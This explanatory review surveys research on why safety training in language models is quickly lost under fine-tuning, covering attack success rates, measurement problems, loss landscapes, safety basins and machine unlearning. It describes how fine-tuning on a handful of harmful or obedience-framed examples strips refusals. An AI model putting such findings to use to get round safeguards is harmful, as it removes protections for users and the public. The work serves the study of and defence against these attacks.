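# Why safety training is lost so quickly in fine-tuning: loss-landscape explanations and their rival

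## How quickly safety is lost, and what has to be explained

The companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software. Anyone who can continue a model's training can remove most of this refusal behavior with very little data, and people who continue the training for an innocent purpose sometimes remove it by accident. Researchers have studied the effect since 2023 and still disagree about its cause.

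A language model is a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities for what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The resulting base model contains knowledge of many subjects, including harmful ones, and has not been trained to refuse anything. In alignment training, the developer then adjusts the weights further using example conversations with good answers, human ratings of the model's own answers, or both. Some of this material pairs harmful requests with refusals. The result is the aligned model, and the difference between its weights and the base model's is the alignment update.

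Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Alignment training is one kind, but here the word means the training a customer or downloader does afterwards, for instance to get a better math tutor. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix, which must be the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 correction to it has only about 131,000 adjustable numbers, under 1% as many.

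### The founding result and its successors

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

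| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (benign) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
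| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (benign) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (benign) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The fine-tuning run on GPT-3.5 Turbo used ten examples and cost less than 20 cents, whereas the developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the model to refuse. None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had become compliant in general rather than just memorizing ten bad answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, weakened safety less, but their users had no reason to expect any damage.

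The models in that study are long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 benign Alpaca examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Extra refusal training beforehand lowered the Llama model's rate to zero but gave little protection against fine-tuning. After the same 100 examples, the rate was 85.7% for a version trained on 256 additional safety examples and 59.6% for one trained on about 10,000.

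In the same data, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 benign examples it was 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the attack success rate was still 71.2%. By then the model had lost much more than its refusals, so it is unclear what its attack success rate measures.

### What a safety score measures

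The simplest way to compute an attack success rate is to search each answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This can misclassify harmless answers. Qi and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one concluding that no link exists. The keyword method flagged the article as harmful because it contained no apology, while GPT-4 rated it harmless. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, noticed the opposite error. A base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the keyword detector counted this as a refusal. This makes the base model look safer than it is, which distorts comparisons with aligned models.

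Most recent studies therefore use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the answer. Judges handle context better, but some assess whether the model complied and others whether the answer is harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fine-tuned Llama model "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply. It also reports that scores vary between runs. In the most extreme case, five runs that differed only in the random seed gave harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. A difference of a few points between two single runs therefore means little, though a jump from 6% to 75% is much larger than this variation.

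Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, raise a more serious objection. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on benign tasks whose answers can be checked, and tracked accuracy and the coherence of the models' text alongside safety. Two of the tasks called for a single letter or a true-or-false answer. Some Qwen models trained on these then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Such answers give no harmful help, but the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of them unsafe. The measured harmfulness of the 8-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on science questions of this kind. The researchers attribute such readings to lost capability that the judge scored as lost safety.

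When the answers stayed coherent, the changes in safety were often small and sometimes favorable. Llama-8B went from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on grade-school math, while Qwen-4B dropped from 27.0% to 8.5%. Even the direction of the change could depend on the test set, since the math-trained Llama-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence with every safety score, which seems sensible. Their results also show that although benign fine-tuning can destroy safety, moderate LoRA training on an ordinary task often does not.

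The original finding also holds when the tampered model has to stay capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning, on 21 models with public weights. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives credit for specific and convincing content as well as compliance. Tampering could push every model above 0.74, though some were base models, which had few refusals to lose. In smaller trials, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise models with 32 and 70 billion weights to 0.86 and 0.93. When they dropped the capability limit, the search for the highest harmfulness score led to a version of Qwen3-8B whose knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

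These are worst cases, found by searching over training settings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.85 across the malicious methods and 0.35 across the benign ones. Even a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) points out that to do harm, a model must both stop refusing and have the ability to carry it out.

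### Three meanings of "quickly"

Fine-tuning can make a model lose its safety after few training examples, few gradient steps, or a small change in the weights. Writers often conflate these, but the explanations depend on distinguishing them.

A gradient step is one adjustment of all the trainable weights. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answers low probability. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate controls the size of the change. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and training may run for many epochs.

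Training on ten examples can therefore take one step or ten thousand. Qi and colleagues' ten-example run on Llama-2 took five steps, so it was quick in both examples and steps. In another experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten dialogues that contained nothing toxic but cast the model as wholly obedient. With the same ten dialogues throughout, the harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. One pass through Dolly used over 14,000 examples but took only on the order of a hundred steps, because each batch was large.

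More training does not always raise the harmfulness rate either. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests, which is another instance of the capability problem.

The number of examples is evidently a poor guide to how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, because steps differ in length and can cancel out. A single step at a high learning rate may move the weights further than a hundred small steps back and forth. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained on benign examples selected for their tendency to break safety, and found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate up to a plateau. Harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and declined as they added more.

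When Guo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, the attack success rate ended at 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the rate under LoRA reached 44.8%, so LoRA delayed the loss of safety more than it prevented it. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had generated, and training on these reduced safety far less. Text to which a model already assigns high probability produces small gradients, so the weights presumably moved less, although the content and format of the answers had also changed.

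### Distance and direction in a model with two weights

A loss landscape is the loss, or some score of behavior, as a function of the weights. With two weights, one can picture it as terrain, where each point on the map is a possible model and the height is its loss. Each loss or score defines its own landscape over the same map, so the fine-tuning task has one and safety has another. Fine-tuning moves the model downhill on the task's landscape, whatever the effect on safety.

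If the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights is 3 along the first weight and 4 along the second, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.04, a total distance of 0.05.

Researchers often express the effect of fine-tuning on behavior as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the aligned model gives outcome $y$ probability $p(y)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $q(y)$, the divergence is the sum of $p(y)\ln(p(y)/q(y))$ over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a model that can only refuse or comply, a fall in the probability of refusal from 99% to 98% gives a divergence of about 0.003, and a fall from 99% to 50% gives about 0.64.

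Curvature links the movement to the effect. It is the rate at which the slope of a landscape changes, so that a narrow ravine has high curvature across it and low curvature along its floor. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat the aligned model's answers as the standard of good behavior, which puts the aligned weights at the bottom of the safety landscape. For small movements the divergence is then approximately half the curvature times the distance squared, added up over the directions. In symbols, with curvatures $c_1$ and $c_2$ and movements $d_1$ and $d_2$:

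$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_1 d_1^2 + c_2 d_2^2\right)$$

Suppose the safety landscape has curvature 100 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. The step above raises the safety loss by 0.045 through the first weight and by only 0.000008 through the second, although the second weight moved further. The second weight would have to move by 3, a hundred times as far as the first weight did, to have the same effect. Doubling the learning rate doubles the distance and quadruples the increase in loss. So a short movement can ruin safety if it runs in a steep direction, even though a much longer one in a flat direction would leave safety intact. Real models have billions of weights, and the steep directions need not line up with individual weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

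### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that alignment training moves the weights only a short distance from the base model, so a little further training is enough to undo it.

A second possible explanation is the shape of the safety landscape, or how safety varies with the model's weights. Peng and colleagues describe a "safety basin", a region around the aligned model in which safety barely changes. But some directions lead out of the basin quickly, and fine-tuning may move the weights in those directions even when its data have nothing to do with safety.

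The third is catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in which a neural network loses a behavior it learned earlier as a by-product of training on something else. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as the first task and the user's data as the second. Nothing in the second task's loss rewards the model for keeping what it learned in the first.

The rival to all of these explanations is reactivation, the view that pretraining produced the unsafe behavior, alignment suppressed it without removing it, and fine-tuning lifts the suppression. In one version, called elasticity, models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior.

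All four accounts can be true of a single training run. In the two-weight model, suppose alignment had changed the first weight by only 0.03, and the fine-tuning step changed it back. The distance was short, the direction was steep, and the step went that way because no safety example in the batch opposed it. The step also restored the first weight to its pretrained value, and the model's old behavior returned. If the step had moved the weight 0.03 the other way, the formula would give the same divergence from the aligned model, and the first three accounts could still apply, but the model would be further from its base model than before the step. The rival account adds a claim about where the fine-tuned model ends up and where its new behavior comes from, and a rise in the attack success rate cannot settle either.

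## The short distance between aligned and base weights

The simplest of the four explanations assumes that the alignment update is short and that a little fine-tuning can easily move the weights just as far. Both assumptions are plausible, at least on some measures of distance. But the argument's weak point is a third assumption it needs to conclude that fine-tuning will undo alignment, which concerns the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

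### Measuring the distance

The Euclidean distance between two models is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to billions. If $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ in the base model and $\theta_{1,i}$ its value in the aligned model, the distance is

$$\|\theta_1-\theta_0\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.001 gives a distance of about 84. Changing only 1% of the weights by 0.01 gives the same distance, so very different updates can move a model equally far.

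Whether an update of length 84 is large depends on the size of the base weights. The relative distance is the length of the update divided by the length of the base model's weight vector. If a typical weight in this example has a size of 0.02, the base vector has a length of about 1,670 and the relative distance is 5%.

One can also compare the models' output probabilities instead of their weights, using KL divergence. The result depends on the test text, because an aligned model and its base model may differ greatly on requests for malware and hardly at all on the next word of a recipe.

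### How small the alignment update is

Some of the best evidence that the update is slight comes from work on compressing it. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compresses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. It keeps only whether each weight went up or down, plus one number for each weight matrix, the average size of the changes. It then adjusts these numbers slightly so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. Storing the difference this way takes about one bit per weight instead of 16.

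They compared the result with a low-rank approximation, which writes the update as a product of two thin matrices, as LoRA does. The scores below measure truthfulness (TruthfulQA), grade-school math (GSM8K) and conversation quality (MT-Bench).

| Version of Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.96 | 13.57 | – |
| Chat model | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| Chat model, one-bit update | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |
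| Chat model, rank-16 update | 42.42 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Chat model, rank-128 update | 43.32 | 11.83 | 5.85 |

So the update survives very coarse rounding, but it does not fit into a few directions per matrix.

An update can be compressible without being short, and the one-bit version is evidence against a simple explanation based on distance. If the changes within a matrix follow a bell curve, replacing each with plus or minus their average size shifts the weights by about 60% of the length of the update itself. Yet the chat model's scores barely changed. Refusals may be more delicate than these scores, but a shift of that length is not enough by itself to destroy what fine-tuning taught. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extended the method and found that performance is much more sensitive to the average size of the changes, where small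 errors could degrade the model noticeably.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores or preferences for answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Many aligned models have been through both stages, so their full alignment update changes most of the weights even if reinforcement learning alone did not.

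The sparsity may be partly an artifact of bfloat16, the format used to store the models' weights, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that gap is rounded away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own reinforcement learning runs in a more precise format and got equally good models with no sparsity. On their account, many of the "unchanged" weights were receiving changes too small to register. That still supports the premise that reinforcement learning moves the weights little, although neither count of changed weights gives the relative distance.

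The second premise, that fine-tuning can cover the same distance, depends on how consistently its steps point in the same direction. Suppose each step shifts every weight by 0.00001. If each weight always shifts in the same direction, 100 steps produce the change of 0.001 from the example above. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and it takes about 10,000 steps. Training on a few similar examples is probably closer to the first case, so the premise seems reasonable for harmful fine-tuning.

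### Alignment in the first few tokens

The outputs of aligned and base models differ mainly at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

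The reason seems to be that alignment training can achieve a good safety score by changing very little. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models can already complete a refusal that starts this way, so alignment training only has to teach the opening. When the researchers began the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's.

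*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern from the gradients. It assumes that once an answer has begun in a certain way, the base model predicts the rest with near certainty. Training has little effect on such predictions, because a token's probability $p$ changes with the score the model assigns it at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Late tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and training leaves the model's behavior there close to that of the base model.

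Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to undo the changes from safety training in the same place, the first tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, the loss and gradients were largest on those tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

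They then tried penalizing changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, with only a weak penalty on the rest. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curves, because it shows that limiting changes to the opening tokens is enough to preserve most refusals. But the penalty applied to outputs and did not limit how far the weights could move, so the result does not show that the aligned weights are close to the base weights.

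Making alignment deeper also only partly protected it against fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It also kept more of its safety training under benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break that training, although the attack success rate was often lower than before.

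Shallowness is also avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but its own model assesses the user's intent before it decides. In that model, the effect of training is spread over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. These measurements do not show whether the deeper changes are harder to remove by fine-tuning.

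### A step of the right length in the wrong direction

Suppose alignment training moves the weights a distance $L$ from the base model, and fine-tuning then moves them another $L$. If fine-tuning exactly reverses the first movement, it restores the base model. If it moves the weights at right angles to the first movement, the model ends up about $1.41L$ from the base, further away than it was before fine-tuning.

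With billions of weights, a random movement is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they agree, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To pick a random direction in $n$ dimensions, one can draw $n$ independent numbers from a bell curve and divide by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to $\sqrt{n}$. The cosine with a fixed direction is then approximately a single bell-curve number divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and its expected absolute value is

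$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

Random changes to the weights will not return an aligned model to its base. In a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine similarity between a random step and the alignment update is typically about 0.00001, positive or negative. A random step as long as the update is therefore equally likely to cancel about a thousandth of a percent of it or to add that much. To cancel the whole update, the step would have to be around 100,000 times as long.

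Fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. If the alignment and fine-tuning updates were confined to the same 100 dimensions but otherwise random, the expected magnitude of the cosine between them would be about 0.08. Harmful examples also reward the answers that alignment training penalized, so their gradients plausibly point back toward the base weights. The next section reports measured angles. There is no such obvious reason to expect training on math problems to reverse alignment. In either case, the shortness of the alignment update does not explain the direction, which has to come from the data or the shape of the loss landscape.

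Nor, as the two-weight example illustrated, does a model have to go back toward its base to lose its refusals.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved, regardless of direction, predicted ordinary forgetting less well than the change in the model's outputs did. They trained a small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

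Even the output measure, KL divergence, looks less reliable elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, the model with the larger divergence had forgotten less. None of these tests measured refusals, but they give little reason to think that distance in the weights is the main cause of the losses from fine-tuning.

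### A test from machine unlearning

The closest experimental test of the distance argument comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the rest are called the retain set. Much as fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training, a little further training often brings the removed material back, which researchers call relearning.

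Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the return of unlearned knowledge in small image classifiers, where it was practical to train a reference model that had never seen the forget set. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. The reference model classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to around that level. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures. Accuracy on the forget set returned to nearly 100% in several of the unlearned models but hardly changed in the reference model.

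The methods that best resisted relearning were generally those that had moved the weights furthest from the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods that increase this distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the retain set, and another directly rewards distance from the original. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods. This is the best evidence for the distance account because the researchers changed the distance deliberately instead of just observing it.

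Two models are linearly connected if there is no barrier of high loss on the straight line between their weights. The easily reversed models were linearly connected to the original, but the reference model was not. However, a method designed to raise a barrier without moving the weights far gave less protection than the methods that maximized distance, so distance was a better predictor of protection than linear connectivity.

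However, the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. A badly damaged network may fail to relearn simply because it has trouble with everything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this problem among 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some recovered little of the forgotten material because their general behavior had collapsed, while two with much less general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy.

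The straight line between models also suggests why total distance could mislead. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested models along the line from an original language model to its unlearned version. For much of the line the models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular points, often late. Models first stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word and lost the underlying knowledge later. If forgetting began only 80% of the way along the line, for example, moving back 20% of the way would restore the knowledge, however long the line was. The relevant distance would then be from the unlearned model to the nearest point where the behavior changes.

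Theory gives distance no special role either. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proves that the excess loss on the forgotten data, summed over the whole course of relearning, cannot exceed the initial gap in loss multiplied by the condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In the two-weight model of the previous section, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, the condition number is 10,000. Distance affects the bound only through the loss. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped landscape, which neural networks do not have, and the bound only limits how slow relearning can be.

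Distance is more useful as a limit on how far to search around a model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, searched for recoverable knowledge within a fixed Euclidean radius of an unlearned image classifier. Most of the unlearning methods they tried left more recoverable knowledge within that radius than retraining without the data did. They argue for judging unlearning by a model's whole neighborhood, not just the model itself. Such a search already accounts for the direction in which knowledge is easiest to recover. It is sensible to ask how far an attacker must move the weights in the most effective direction, but we can't infer that from the length of the alignment update.

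### Which weights moved

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) dispute Siddiqui and colleagues' conclusion. They propose that resistance to relearning depends on whether unlearning changed the right weights, and they score this with the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG).

Each weight in a network multiplies an input signal. Let $f_j$ be the average strength of input $j$ when the model reads text from the forget set, and $r_j$ its strength on the retain set. For the weight $W_{ij}$ attached to that input, Chen and colleagues define an importance for forgetting, $F$, and an importance for retention, $R$. They compare both with $D$, the squared change that unlearning made to each weight:

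$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{f_j}{r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{r_j}{f_j},\qquad \text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's input is four times as strong on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second's is four times as strong on the retain set as on the forget set. Then $F$ is (4, 0.25) and $R$ is (0.25, 4). An update that changes only the first weight scores 0.94, and one that changes only the second scores −0.94. An update that changes both equally scores zero, whatever its size.

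The rationale for the measure is that a weight's gradient is proportional to the strength of its input, so training on text that does not activate an input cannot change the weights attached to it. If unlearning has mainly altered weights whose inputs respond to the forgotten material, later training on other material cannot restore them. This argument holds only for small weight changes, and it is weaker when the attacker has some of the forgotten data, because that data activates the inputs.

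Chen and colleagues tested the measure under this harder condition, with fine-tuning on both the forget set and the retain set. They used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights that had learned a set of invented facts and then unlearned part of it by various methods. They measured relearning by how much easier the forgotten answers became to extract. The table gives rank correlations, which are −1 when a higher score always goes with less relearning and 0 when there is no relation. Because they had designed one of the unlearning methods, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), around the same idea as the measure, they repeated the calculation without it.

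| Models | Distance, all methods | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, all methods | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

After the researchers excluded collapsed models, 30 unlearned models remained, 24 of them without FRP. On this evidence, distance predicts little, and for the larger model without FRP the correlation has the wrong sign.

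Another experiment, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, shows more clearly that the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its length. The original model answered 58.3% of a set of questions about hacking correctly. Random noise that moved its weights by 404 units lowered this only to 56.2%. An unlearning method called RMU moved them by 26 units, a fifteenth as far, and lowered accuracy to 47.9%, but fine-tuning on the retain set brought it back to 55.2%. FRP moved the weights by 443 units, about as far as the noise, and lowered accuracy to 42.9%, where it stayed after the same fine-tuning. But FRP also reduced general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8% on MMLU, so some of its advantage may come from general damage to the model, which also makes the image experiments harder to interpret.

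FRP and one other method in the comparison set selected weights to zero, and they score far higher on FRAG than methods that adjust all weights by gradient steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates these two groups much better than it ranks the gradient methods among themselves. In their averages for the 1-billion-weight model, RMU has the highest score of the four gradient methods and also relearns the most, whereas a higher score should predict less relearning. This weakness matters because alignment training also works by gradient steps.

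### From removed knowledge to refusal

The unlearning experiments are limited evidence about refusal because unlearning tries to delete information, whereas an aligned model usually still has the information and has learned not to give it out. A model must recover something specific to relearn a forgotten fact, but it only has to start its answer differently to stop refusing. There are probably many more ways to stop refusing, so if distance from the original model is a poor guide to relearning, it is likely to be a worse guide to the loss of refusals.

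The reference model that made Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment so clear is also hard to reproduce in studies of refusal. A later section discusses the nearest equivalent, a model whose developers filtered harmful content out of its pretraining data.

The argument about gradients carries over better, because it applies to any behavior that depends on particular weights. If refusals depended only on weights whose inputs are active for harmful requests and silent otherwise, training on ordinary instructions could not change those weights. But Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 benign Alpaca examples removed most refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so refusal in that model probably shares many weights with everyday behavior. This overlap would help explain why harmless data can weaken refusals, regardless of how far alignment moved the weights.

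A direct test of whether distance protects refusal would vary the distance between aligned and base weights while holding behavior fixed. One could align several copies of a base model so that their weights move different distances, keep the copies that refuse equally often and are equally capable, and give them all the same fine-tuning. If distance does protect refusal, the copies furthest from the base model should keep refusing the longest.

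## Safety basins: how wide they are, and in which directions

Researchers have moved an aligned model's weights in chosen directions to see how far they can go before the model stops refusing. They agree that it keeps refusing after large random changes. It stops after a far smaller change in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes. The safety basin can therefore be correctly described as either "wide" or "narrow", depending on the direction.

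### Drawing the landscape

Peng and colleagues start from the aligned weights $\theta$, choose a direction $\hat d$, and measure safety at regular steps along it:

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\hat d)$$

Here $S$ is the attack success rate on 80 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. For a random direction, they draw one number per weight from a bell curve. They then rescale these numbers so that the change to each layer $i$ is as long as that layer's own weight vector:

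$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

They call this layer normalization, and it means that $\alpha=0.1$ moves every layer's weights by 10% of their norm. Otherwise, the same noise could barely affect a layer with large weights but ruin one with small weights, and comparisons between models would be of little use.

The other kind of direction is the difference between two models, $\theta'-\theta$, so that $\alpha=0$ is the first model, $\alpha=1$ is the second, and the values in between are blends of the two. Moving along two directions at once gives a surface instead of a curve.

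The researchers plotted random-direction landscapes for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, the attack success rate barely changed near the aligned weights and then rose almost in a single step. This flat region with its steep edge is the safety basin. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects declined more gradually, and on two of them it peaked slightly away from the original weights.

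Safety was also flat near the chat end of the line from the Llama 2 base model to its chat version, so a small step straight back toward the base model did not make Llama 2 unsafe. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because the fact that fine-tuning breaks safety so easily had suggested that an aligned model sits on a sharp point.

To reduce a landscape to one number, they proposed the VISAGE score, the average safety margin over random perturbations of up to half the length of each layer:

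$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\,[\,100-S(\alpha)\,],\quad\text{where } S(\alpha)<100$$

Peng and colleagues average this over three random directions. The condition at the end excludes every point where all the attacks succeed, so if the attack success rate jumped straight from 0% to 100% at the basin's edge, a wide basin and a narrow one would both score 100. They describe VISAGE as a measure of average depth and leave width to future work, which makes it an odd tool for deciding how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe.

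### What the score predicts

They then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate to 90.0% on the smaller set of 80 requests. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate was only 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

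Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance, since the model with the higher score ended up safer. The evidence for this is thin. They compared only two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Llama 2 was already safer before fine-tuning. The gap between them after fine-tuning is 1 to 4 percentage points, which could easily be variation between runs. Vicuna's VISAGE score is also 73.26 in this comparison but 77.37 in another that used its default prompt, a discrepancy a third as large as the difference between the two models' scores.

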